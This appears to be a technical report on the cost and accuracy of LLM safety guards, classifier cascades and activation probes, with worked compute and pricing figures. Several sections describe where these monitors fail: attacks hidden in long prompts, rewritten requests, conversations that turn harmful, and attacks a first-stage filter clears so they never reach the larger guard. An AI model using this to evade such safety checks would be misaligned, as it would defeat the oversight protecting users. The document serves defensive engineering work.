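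| Base model | Weights (calculated) | Measured peak memory | Extra delay per 1,000 input tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 3.2 GiB | 4.69 GiB | 20.8 ms | 96.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 7.5 GiB | 8.78 GiB | 62.1 ms | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.2 GiB | 15.63 GiB | 86.6 ms | 97.7% |

Each of the three versions uses 1.3 to 1.5 GiB of memory beyond its weights. The largest needs more than three times the memory of the smallest, and its recall is one point higher. These recall figures are biased upward because the researchers chose each version's final checkpoint by its score on the same test set. A separately trained version of the largest guard had a recall of 87.7% on data from sources left out of training.

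Part of the extra memory is the key-value cache. A language model stores two vectors per layer for every token, so that later tokens can refer back to earlier ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so each token takes:

2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

A 1,500-token text therefore needs about 0.2 GB, which is small compared with the 16 GB of weights. But 64 such texts processed at once need 12.6 GB, and so does a single agent log of about 96,000 tokens.

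The memory use of very small guards does not fall in proportion to their size. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, measured 1.0 GB for an encoder with 22 million parameters and 3.1 GB for one with 304 million. They contrast these figures with 78 GB for GuardReasoner, which its developers reported for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The weights of the largest model would fill only 16 GB, and 78 GB is almost all the memory of an 80 GB GPU, so the figure probably includes memory that the serving software reserved in advance and the guard did not need.

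### Arithmetic per token

A language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter per token. Suppose that a 70-billion-parameter generator and its guard each process 1,500 tokens:

- Generator: 2 × 70 billion × 1,500 = 210 trillion operations
- 8-billion-parameter guard: 2 × 8 billion × 1,500 = 24 trillion, or 11% extra
- 0.6-billion-parameter guard: 2 × 0.6 billion × 1,500 = 1.8 trillion, or about 1% extra

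The general formula is:

added compute = (guard parameters × guard tokens) / (generator parameters × generator tokens)

When the guard and the generator process the same number of tokens, the guard's share of total compute depends only on the ratio of their sizes. The same guard can add little compute to a large generator and double the total for a small one.

| Guard | Added to a 70-billion-parameter generator | Added to an 8-billion-parameter generator |
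|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| 4 billion | 5.7% | 50% |
| 8 billion | 11.4% | 100% |

An input guard and an output guard together often process more tokens than the generator. If the 1,500 tokens are a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the input guard processes 1,000 tokens and the output guard 1,500, for a total of 2,500. Using the 8-billion-parameter model for both adds 19% to the larger generator's compute.

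*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber in which the guard's instructions and policy make up about 93% of its input tokens. Because this text is the same for every request, the software can compute its key-value cache once and reuse it. Without that reuse, the guard would process about 14 times as many tokens.

### Why the share of GPU time differs

Memory speed limits decoding, so GPU time isn't proportional to the operation count. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, according to *H100 GPU Cloud* (2026), and can perform nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. To write one token, the 70-billion-parameter generator needs 140 billion operations, which take about 0.14 ms of one GPU's time. It also has to read 140 GB of weights, which takes 42 ms of GPU time, split between at least two GPUs because the weights don't fit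 on one. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators avoid much of this waste by generating many answers at once, because each read of the weights then produces one token for every answer. A guard that outputs a one-token verdict has little of this waste, because it processes the whole text in parallel.

The next table gives estimated GPU time for the same request with an 8-billion-parameter output guard. The estimates assume prefill reaches half the GPU's peak speed, which is realistic because the delays Jia and colleagues measured imply 41% to 56% of peak on their GPU. They leave out the time to read the key-value cache.

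| | One answer at a time | 32 answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Generator processes the prompt | 0.28 s | 0.28 s |
| Generator writes the answer | 20.9 s | 0.65 s |
| Guard processes both | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| GPU time added by the guard | 0.2% | 5% |

The guard's relative overhead grows as the generator runs more efficiently. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, the same guard adds 2% when answers are generated one at a time and 45% when 32 are generated at once. Counting operations gives a figure of 100%, which overstates the overhead in both cases.

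A guard that reasons before giving its verdict loses this advantage. Writing 300 tokens of reasoning raises the guard's operation count by only a fifth, but next to the 70-billion-parameter generator, it raises the guard's share of GPU time from 0.2% to 7% for single requests, and from 5% to 10% if the guard also handles 32 texts at once.

### Repeated checks of a growing text

Checking an answer while the generator writes it can multiply the cost. Suppose the guard checks the 500-token answer every 50 tokens and starts from the beginning each time. It processes 1,050 tokens, then 1,100, and so on up to 1,500. For a prompt of p tokens, an answer of L tokens and K evenly spaced checks, the total is:

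tokens processed = K × p + L × (K + 1) / 2

In this example, the guard would process 12,750 tokens instead of 1,500. An 8-billion-parameter guard would perform 204 trillion operations, almost as many as the 70-billion-parameter generator. A 0.6-billion-parameter guard would add only 7% to the generator's operations.

A streaming guard avoids reprocessing earlier tokens by keeping its cache between checks, as Anthropic's first streaming classifiers do (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The 8-billion-parameter guard then still needs 11% as many operations as the generator, but it has to read its 16 GB of weights for every token, while the generator reads 140 GB. When the software handles one answer at a time, the guard adds about 11% to GPU time, roughly 50 times as much as a single check at the end would add.

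The same problem affects agents, whose histories can become very long. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 500 tokens, the final history has 10,000 tokens, but a guard that reprocesses the whole history at every step handles 105,000 in total. At the rates that Jia and colleagues measured, this takes their smallest guard 2.2 seconds and their largest 9.1 seconds. With a reusable cache, the times would fall to roughly 0.2 and 0.9 seconds.

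### A mixture-of-experts guard at Uber

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. OpenAI's smaller safeguard model and Uber's guard, Qwen3-30B-A3B, both work this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its weights take up about 30 GB when stored at 8 bits, nearly twice as much as those of an 8-billion-parameter guard at 16 bits, but in the worked example it would add only about 4% to the larger generator's compute.

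Uber uses a guard to keep customer-facing agents on task. It blocks attacks as well as harmless requests that an agent wasn't built for, such as medical questions to a ride-booking assistant. Pal and colleagues compared five models for this task. Recall here is the share of generic attacks blocked, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests blocked, measured on the broadest of three sets.

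| Model | Parameters | Median delay | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 81 ms | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 168 ms | 88% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 170 ms | 93% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (deployed) | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 95 ms | 85% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30 billion | 150 ms | 93% | 4% |

The deployed model has the lowest recall of the five. Uber chose it because it almost never blocks legitimate requests and meets the 100 ms latency target. Qwen3-VL-30B had eight points higher recall with only a few more false alarms, but it was too slow. The table doesn't compare the models at the same false positive rate, so it can't show which is the best detector.

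Uber then tuned its servers for this workload, with a cached policy and a one-token verdict. On a single accelerator handling 5 to 50 checks a second, the median delay stayed between 19 and 25 ms, and 90% of checks finished within about 61 ms. The 99th percentile rose more with load, from 77 ms at 5 checks a second to 104 ms at 50, and passed 100 ms at 30. These times cover only the model call, which may be why they are much shorter than those in the table.

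The GPU was never more than 65% busy in this test, so an operator who cares about the slowest 1% of requests has to leave a good part of each GPU unused. Uber also limits prompts to 4,096 tokens, which bounds both memory use and the worst delays. The limit excludes 2.1% of its production prompts, which the system rejects before they reach the GPU.

### From GPU-hours to dollars

GPU prices rose during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. Later in the year, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H100 rents had risen 35% since January. For rental without a contract, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 and a market median near $3.39. Narahari writes for Akash, which rents out GPUs, and last updated the page in November.

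The conversion is:

cost per million checks = 1,000,000 × GPU-seconds per check / 3,600 × price per GPU-hour

In the worked example, the 8-billion-parameter guard needs 0.048 GPU-seconds per check. A million checks take 13.3 GPU-hours, or about $45 at $3.39 an hour. The 0.6-billion-parameter guard needs one GPU-hour, or $3.39. The 70-billion-parameter generator, writing 32 answers at once, needs about 259 GPU-hours, or $880. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists reserved blocks on Amazon's cloud at $5.97 per H100-hour as of October 2026. At that price, the 8-billion-parameter guard's million checks would cost $80.

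These sums assume that the GPU is never idle. Uber's measurements show how much idle time can add to the cost. At 50 checks a second, a million checks take 5.6 hours on one accelerator. Pal and colleagues don't name the accelerator, but an H100 at the median price would cost about $19 for that time. At 5 checks a second, the same million takes 55.6 hours and would cost $188. A dedicated H100 for a product with only 100,000 checks a day would cost $81 a day, or more than $800 per million checks, whatever the size of the guard.

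At low traffic, a small guard saves money mainly because it fits on a cheaper GPU. Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* lists an RTX 4000 Ada from $0.52 an hour, or about $12 a day, and a 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 at $3.00 an hour. The RTX 4000 Ada has 20 GB of memory, enough for a 4-billion-parameter guard at 16 bits but not for Uber's model at 8 bits. Some distilled classifiers run on a CPU and need no GPU.

A builder can also pay per token instead of paying for idle GPUs. OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, lists OpenAI's smaller safeguard model at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. A million checks, each with 1,500 tokens of input and 300 of reasoning, would cost $112.50 + $90 = $202.50. For the product with 100,000 checks a day, that is about $20 a day.

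*MiniGuard-v0.1*, a post by the AI company Prem, reports that the company's own 0.6-billion-parameter guard costs $15.54 per million requests and NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard costs $46.93. The post doesn't give the GPU price or throughput behind these figures, so readers can't recalculate them. They are still plausible, because one would expect a guard with 13 times as many parameters to cost only about three times as much if both guards have fixed overheads and generate their verdicts token by token.

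At 10 million requests a day, the cost difference is $314 a day, or about $115,000 a year. On Prem's production data, MiniGuard's F1 was 91.1% of the larger guard's, so the operator would have to weigh the saving against the additional errors.

### What laboratories disclose

OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, or about 19% of the compute used for everything else. It didn't say what "total compute" includes. The company often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of compute for safety checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

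OpenAI limits the compute its reasoning model uses by having small, fast classifiers select which content the model examines. In some cases, the reasoning model also runs asynchronously so users don't have to wait for it, though this doesn't reduce the compute.

Anthropic's disclosure is more detailed. Sharma and colleagues report an overhead of 23.7% for a pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and guarding the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With these classifiers, the system blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The overhead is an estimate from Anthropic's token prices, not a measurement of GPU time. The average request in a sample of 1,000 had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. At the list prices of the time, the calculation is:

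- Sonnet: 19,323 × $3 per million + 607 × $15 per million = $0.0671
- Classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80 per million = $0.0159

The ratio is 23.8%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Nearly all of it comes from the input classifier, because the inputs are long. The output classifier adds less than 1%, but only because the estimate assumes it checks each complete answer once. The real classifier checks every token as it arrives, which takes more GPU time.

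An earlier prototype used classifiers built on Sonnet itself, and by the same method its overhead would be about 89%. Using a smaller model might have reduced detection, since Sharma and colleagues found in a separate experiment with five model sizes that larger classifiers consistently caught more at a fixed false positive rate. But the Haiku classifiers also had better training data and recalibrated thresholds. When retrained on the prototype's rules, they let through fewer attacks than the prototype did from a sample of the prompts that human testers had used against it. That comparison probably favours the newer classifiers, because the testers had designed those attacks for the prototype. The newer classifiers refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype.

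## Small guards backed by large ones, and guards that read the generator's activations

A builder can combine guard sizes in a cascade, where a small guard checks everything and sends only selected items to a large one, so the large guard runs on a fraction of the traffic. Families with more than one size, such as HaloGuard 1.0, suit this design. A probe can do the first check with almost no extra compute because it uses activations the generator has already produced.

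### What a cascade costs and catches

In the simplest cascade, the large guard has to confirm every flag. The small guard checks each item at a cost of c1 and sends a share a of the items to the large guard, which costs c2 per item. The software blocks an item only if both guards flag it:

expected cost per item = c1 + a × c2

recall = r1 × r2

Here r1 is the share of unsafe items that the small guard flags, and r2 is the share of those that the large guard confirms. Since r2 is at most 1, the cascade's recall can't exceed r1. An unsafe item that the small guard clears never reaches the large guard. False positive rates multiply in the same way, so many false alarms from the small guard are acceptable as long as the large one removes most of them.

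Suppose a product generates a million outputs, of which 10,000 are unsafe. Checking all million outputs costs $3.39 with the 0.6-billion-parameter guard from the previous section and $45 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Suppose the large guard flags 95% of the unsafe outputs it receives and 1% of the safe ones. The table compares a strict threshold for the small guard, with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and a loose one, with 98% recall and a 15% false positive rate.

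| Arrangement | Sent to the large guard | Unsafe outputs blocked | Safe outputs blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, strict threshold | 17,900 | 7,600 | 99 | $4.20 |
| Cascade, loose threshold | 158,300 | 9,310 | 1,485 | $10.51 |
| Large guard alone | 1,000,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | $45.00 |

With the strict threshold, the small guard clears 2,000 unsafe outputs, which therefore never reach the large guard. Loosening the threshold cuts total misses from 2,400 to 690. The cascade then costs two and a half times as much, but still less than a quarter of the cost of running the large guard on everything.

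The example treats the two guards' errors as independent. In practice, different guards often wrongly flag the same harmless prompts, so the large guard would probably confirm more than 1% of the false alarms. It would also confirm more than 95% of the true flags, because the unsafe items that a small guard catches tend to be easy to detect.

In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached this ceiling at Alibaba when they put a separate 8-billion-parameter guard after a probe. On a set of jailbreaks, adding the guard raised precision from 95.2% to 98.3% but left recall at 95.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 62 unsafe items, in which the guard removed two of three false alarms. The probe alone flagged 0.215% of ordinary answers, and the second check reduced the share blocked to 0.056%.

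Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade whose first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per item, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per item. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Anthropic reports. When escalation is this rare, the best way to save is to make the first stage cheaper. Halving its cost would reduce the total by 38%, while halving the share of traffic escalated would reduce it by only about 12%.

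### Escalating only the uncertain cases

A second design gives the small guard two thresholds. The software passes anything that scores below the low threshold and blocks anything above the high one, and the large guard decides the cases in between. Among those cases, the large guard can pass items that the small guard scored as probably harmful and block items scored as probably safe.

recall = b + m × r2

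In this formula, b is the share of unsafe items above the high threshold, m is the share between the two thresholds, and r2 is the large guard's recall on that middle group.

Suppose that the low threshold in the example is the loose one, and that 60% of unsafe outputs and 0.1% of safe ones score above the high threshold. The large guard receives about 151,000 outputs, and the total cost is $10.20. Recall is 60% + 38% × 0.95 = 96.1%, slightly more than the large guard achieves alone, because the small guard's flags above the high threshold stand even where the large guard would have overturned them. For the same reason, the system blocks about 2,465 safe outputs, 980 more than when the large guard has to confirm every flag.

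Requiring the large guard to confirm flags therefore suits a product where needless refusals are the main worry, while escalating only middle scores works when the small guard's confident flags are nearly always right. Both designs miss unsafe items that score below the low threshold, so recall can't exceed 98% in either.

### SafeRoute

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a router to predict whether the large guard would do any better than the small one, because a score near the threshold shows only that the small guard's classification is uncertain.

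They ran the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 on labelled prompts and answers from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest. They labelled an item 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large one right, and 0 otherwise. Items that both guards got wrong were also labelled 0 because running the large guard would not have helped. Few items were labelled 1, so the researchers added seven paraphrases of each training item and balanced the two labels during training.

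The router is a three-layer network that takes as input the small guard's hidden state at the last token, which the small guard already computes for its own classification. If the router's score exceeds a threshold, the large guard classifies the item. Unlike a cascade that relies on the small guard's score, the router can in principle send the large guard an item that the small guard classified as safe with high confidence.

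On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard has an F1 of 67.0 and the large one 70.5. A perfect router would reach 81.0 while using the large guard on only 5.09% of items. It would beat the large guard because it would keep the small guard's verdict wherever the large one would be wrong.

The trained router is far from perfect. Its F1 at picking the right items to escalate is 0.54 on this test set, compared with 0.29 for a rule that escalates whenever the small guard is uncertain. Lee and colleagues show how often the router escalates only in plots, but the F1 score sets limits. The test set has 1,689 items, of which 86 deserve escalation. If the router sends on E items and T of them are correct choices, then:

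F1 = 2T / (E + 86)

T can't exceed E or 86, so an F1 of 0.54 means E is between about 32 and 230. The router therefore escalates between about 2% and 14% of items.

With this router, the pair of guards comes close to the large guard's F1 and adds less delay than the uncertainty rules. The router's average F1 at choosing items for the large guard is 0.50 over six test sets, compared with 0.35 for the basic uncertainty rule, but on OpenAI's moderation set it scores lower than that rule (0.35 against 0.42). The researchers trained the router only on WildGuardMix, and they warn that it depends heavily on how well its training data represents the hard cases. An operator would need to retrain it on their own traffic.

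In one experiment relevant to probes, they replaced the small guard's hidden state with the output of a separate text encoder, and the router overfitted badly and failed on new data. A model's internal state evidently contains information about the model's likely mistakes that another model can't easily recover from the text.

### GuardChain

The first stage can also run without a GPU. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built GuardChain, which has three stages:

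1. A filter looks for fixed text patterns associated with attacks.
2. LightGBM, a set of decision trees that runs on an ordinary processor, scores the prompt from the frequencies of its words and character sequences.
3. Mamba-130M, a language model with 130 million parameters, runs on a GPU and decides the prompts that LightGBM scores between 0.35 and 0.65.

The researchers first tested the system on prompts from the same nine sources as its training data. They then trained it on four sources and tested it on 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts from the other five. The table shows F1 for the familiar sources. For the new ones, it shows recall and the number of harmless prompts blocked, because 97% of those test prompts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 98.5. For the two single models, the number of harmless prompts blocked is calculated from their published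 precision and recall.

| System | F1, familiar sources | Recall, new sources | Harmless prompts blocked, new sources | Cost per million, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 96.8 | 26.0% | about 3 of 100 | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M alone | 96.0 | 97.5% | about 41 of 100 | $6.80 |
| GuardChain | 91.1 | 40.2% | 7 of 100 | $4.15 |

On familiar sources, the cascade does worse than either model alone. The text filter and LightGBM together already score only 90.9, so the loss occurs before the GPU stage. One possible cause is that the filter classifies 18% of prompts with no further check. Another is that the cascade uses a decision threshold of 0.5, while LightGBM worked best on this data at 0.33.

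GuardChain misses most attacks from new sources. LightGBM gives almost no weight to words that were absent from its training data, so it scores an unfamiliar attack as harmless with high confidence and never passes it to the GPU model. Majhi and colleagues report that 72.2% of attacks (2,307) were lost this way. But Mamba-130M later caught 397 of those, so LightGBM must have escalated them, and the share it confidently cleared is at most 60%. Widening the escalation band from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of the boundary helped, but no reasonable band will include an attack that scores close to zero.

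Mamba-130M looks much better on these attacks, but it also blocks about two fifths of the harmless prompts. The gap would probably narrow if the guards were compared at the same false positive rate, but 100 harmless prompts are too few to tell by how much.

The saving is also smaller than Majhi and colleagues estimate. Their figure of $3.58 per million requests on the new sources leaves out LightGBM's cost for the prompts it escalates. With that cost included, the cascade formula gives $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15, about 39% less than running the GPU model alone. GuardChain doesn't save time, because LightGBM takes 49 ms per prompt and Mamba-130M takes 24 ms.

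### How a probe works

LightGBM fails on new attacks because it knows only which words a prompt contains. A probe is at least as cheap, but its input comes from a model that has already processed the meaning of the text. It works as follows:

1. The generator processes the prompt and writes its answer as usual, computing activations for each token at every layer.
2. The serving software copies the activations from one or more layers. The generator's own computation doesn't change.
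3. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token.
4. The software combines the scores of many tokens, for instance by averaging them or taking the highest.
5. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the exchange or sends it to a larger guard.

For a linear probe, the third step is:

z_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. To train the probe, developers run the generator on labelled examples and adjust only w and b.

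In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the generator has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, and a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe is tiny, but the quality of its input depends on the generator's size, so the usual notion of guard size hardly applies.

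Training a probe to check an answer as the generator writes it poses a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Take two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. A probe trained to predict the final label at every token would learn to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Anthropic's training method instead weights the error at each token by how harmful the probe currently considers it:

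weight of token t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z_s) over all tokens s)

Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give a low score to the opening of a harmful exchange without penalty. In a harmless exchange, any token with a high score gets a large weight and a large penalty. The scores in this formula are averages over 16 tokens, so one odd token can't trigger a flag by itself. In Anthropic's tests, the weighting and the averaging each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best.

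### Anthropic's probe and its backup

Anthropic trained such a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared it with two classifiers, one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one on an internal model about a third the size. They set each to refuse 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations, then ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. The probe beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the Haiku one. It missed about 1.4% of successful attacks when it used every layer, and more when it used fewer. But it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

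Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. It also beat averaging the two separate classifiers, which costs more to run. The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe adds evidence that a second text classifier wouldn't. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same data they tested on, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

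The pair also works as a cascade, in which the probe checks everything and the Haiku classifier runs only when the probe's score is high enough. At the same 0.1% refusal rate, the cascade let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier running on everything, and used a hundredth of the compute. Because the probe uses almost no compute, this implies that the classifier handled only about 1% of the load.

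The version built for production protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, so a high probe score still counts when the classifier's score is lower. The probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic to the classifier, so the system uses about 18 times less compute than running the classifier on everything. The table compares it with Anthropic's earlier designs. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

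| System | Relative compute | Serious breaches | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade formula accounts for the last step. If the first stage adds no compute and escalates 5.5% of cases, compute falls from 0.43 to 0.055 units, a factor of 7.9, matching the ratio of 27.8 to 3.5. The cascade explains less of the previous step. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third systems, but a factor of 3 came from a newer and better optimised model.

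The evidence on robustness is weaker. The production system had the lowest rate of serious breaches, but this was based on only one breach in 198,000 attempts. The first system's rate would predict about four, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the testers' rewards between rounds. The figures support the claim that the probe made the system far cheaper to run with no sign of lost protection, but they don't establish that it is safer than the earlier systems.

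### Google's probes and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes that use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking the model for help with cyberattacks. They compared these probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. The table gives the share of attacks missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, by the probe they selected, and by a simple linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt.

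| Kind of attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Requests rewritten to evade detection | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The simple probe misses nearly every harmful request in a long prompt because it averages over the whole prompt, which dilutes the signal. These prompts run to about 900,000 tokens, so a 100-token request would make up one nine-thousandth of the average. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This solves the problem without long prompts in the training data. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much.

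The selected probe is as good as Flash on short prompts and better on long ones, but it misses twice as many conversations that turn harmful and twice as many rewritten requests. It also wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.3% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues combine these errors into one figure, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The probe's combined error is 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

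Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts the probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide and most of them overlap. The researchers also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cascade formula, sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so either the escalated prompts are much shorter than average or the two figures describe different thresholds.

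A more capable second stage didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more than Flash, yet the cascade with Flash had a lower error at every level of spending. Pro missed 16% of the short attacks, about twice as many as Flash, but raised fewer false alarms. Both models answered yes or no to a fixed instruction, so part of the difference may come from how each interpreted the instruction rather than how well it could tell attacks from harmless prompts.

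### The same probe design on larger generators

If a probe relies on the generator's representations of the text, a larger generator should make it more accurate. Lin and colleagues tested their probe, PGuard, on four Qwen models with 8 billion to 122 billion parameters. PGuard takes activations from three layers and learns how much weight to give each layer at every token. One version scores each token separately, and two others also keep a running summary of the text so far. The table gives F1 scores for one of the two versions that keep a summary.

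| Generator | Prompts | Answers | Jailbreaks | Cyber and weapons risks | Prompts with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 83.0 | 84.5 | 93.0 | 70.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 83.6 | 86.0 | 93.7 | 78.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 84.6 | 86.3 | 93.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 85.1 | 85.7 | 94.4 | 76.1 | 74.5 |

The largest generator has 15 times the parameters of the smallest, but PGuard gains only about two points on prompts and one on answers. Much of the improvement on cyber and weapons risks comes between the 8- and 9-billion-parameter generators, and the 9-billion one is also from a newer generation of Qwen. The one clear benefit of size was on prompts with images, where F1 for the version that scores each token by itself rose from 63.5 with the 9-billion-parameter generator to 79.8 with the 122-billion-parameter one. On text, the activations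 of a fairly small model seem to contain most of what the probe can use.

These scores are close to those of a separate guard, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which in strict mode scored 81.4 on prompts and 86.6 on answers in the same tests. PGuard on the 9-billion-parameter generator flagged 13.7% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 10.3% for Qwen3Guard.

PGuard's calculations take little compute, but extracting activations from a busy server can slow the generator. Before optimisation, one version reduced the largest generator's output by 4.6%, partly because the server had to wait for the probe's results. Lin and colleagues cut the loss to 0.8–2.3% across all versions, mainly by scoring fewer tokens and removing the wait. In their comparison, adding a large separate guard raised serving costs to as much as 2.7 times those of the generator alone.

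### What a probe depends on

A probe needs access to the generator's activations. A company that runs its own model or an open one has this access. A company that uses another firm's model through an API usually gets only text, so it has to rely on whatever probes the provider runs or add its own text guard.

A probe also works only with the generator it was trained on, because the activations it reads mean something else in the next version. PGuard's developers had to choose layers and train again for every generator, even within one model family. The threshold needs resetting too. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the same procedure gave very different false positive rates on different generators. A text guard can stay in place when the generator changes, although its recall may shift. If it takes a written policy, it can also follow a new rule at once, whereas a probe needs new labelled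 examples.

The most serious limit of a probe is that it can fail on the same harmful requests as the generator. If the generator doesn't detect that a request is harmful, its activations may contain little for the probe to detect. Lin and colleagues name role-play and fictional framing as cases that need study. They tested only fixed sets of attacks, not attackers who adapt to the defence. Google's tests covered prompts but not answers, and Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

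A separate text guard makes partly different mistakes from the probe, which is why Anthropic's combination of the two works so well. In a cascade, though, the text guard never receives an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless, just as GuardChain's GPU model never received the attacks that LightGBM had cleared. An operator can measure how many attacks are lost this way by sending the text guard a small random sample of the traffic that the probe passed. At Anthropic's escalation rate of 5.5%, a sample of 1% of all traffic would raise the text guard's cost by less than a fifth.

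## How the generator's strength changes the errors a guard must catch

A probe can miss the same harmful requests that its generator misses, and a separate text guard may do so to a lesser extent. An output guard receives only the answers its generator writes, so its recall depends on both the guard and the generator and can change when the operator replaces the generator.

The clearest measurements of this effect come from mathematics and other problems with known answers, where researchers can identify errors without relying on a policy or an annotator's opinion.

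### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. There were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning exercises. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. A model acting as verifier received a problem and a sample of the solutions, but not the correct answer. It explained its reasoning and labelled each solution "correct" or "incorrect".

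Zhou and colleagues report a true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects. If wrong solutions are treated as unsafe answers, this rate is the verifier's recall. Their true positive rate, the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, is then one minus its false positive rate.

Strong generators fail mainly on hard problems, and that alone could make their errors harder to catch. The researchers therefore measured recall only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per problem from each generator.

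In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The 17% may be unusually low because Alibaba made both models, and related models can share errors. In all three subjects, recall fell for nearly all verifiers as generators became stronger. The trend also appeared with a 235-billion-parameter verifier, two reasoning verifiers, and two other sets of instructions.

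The guard misses 32% of the weaker generator's wrong solutions (68% recall) and 83% of the stronger generator's (17% recall). If those rates held for all of each generator's errors, the stronger generator would have to make about 61% fewer errors than the weaker one before the pipeline let through fewer wrong answers.

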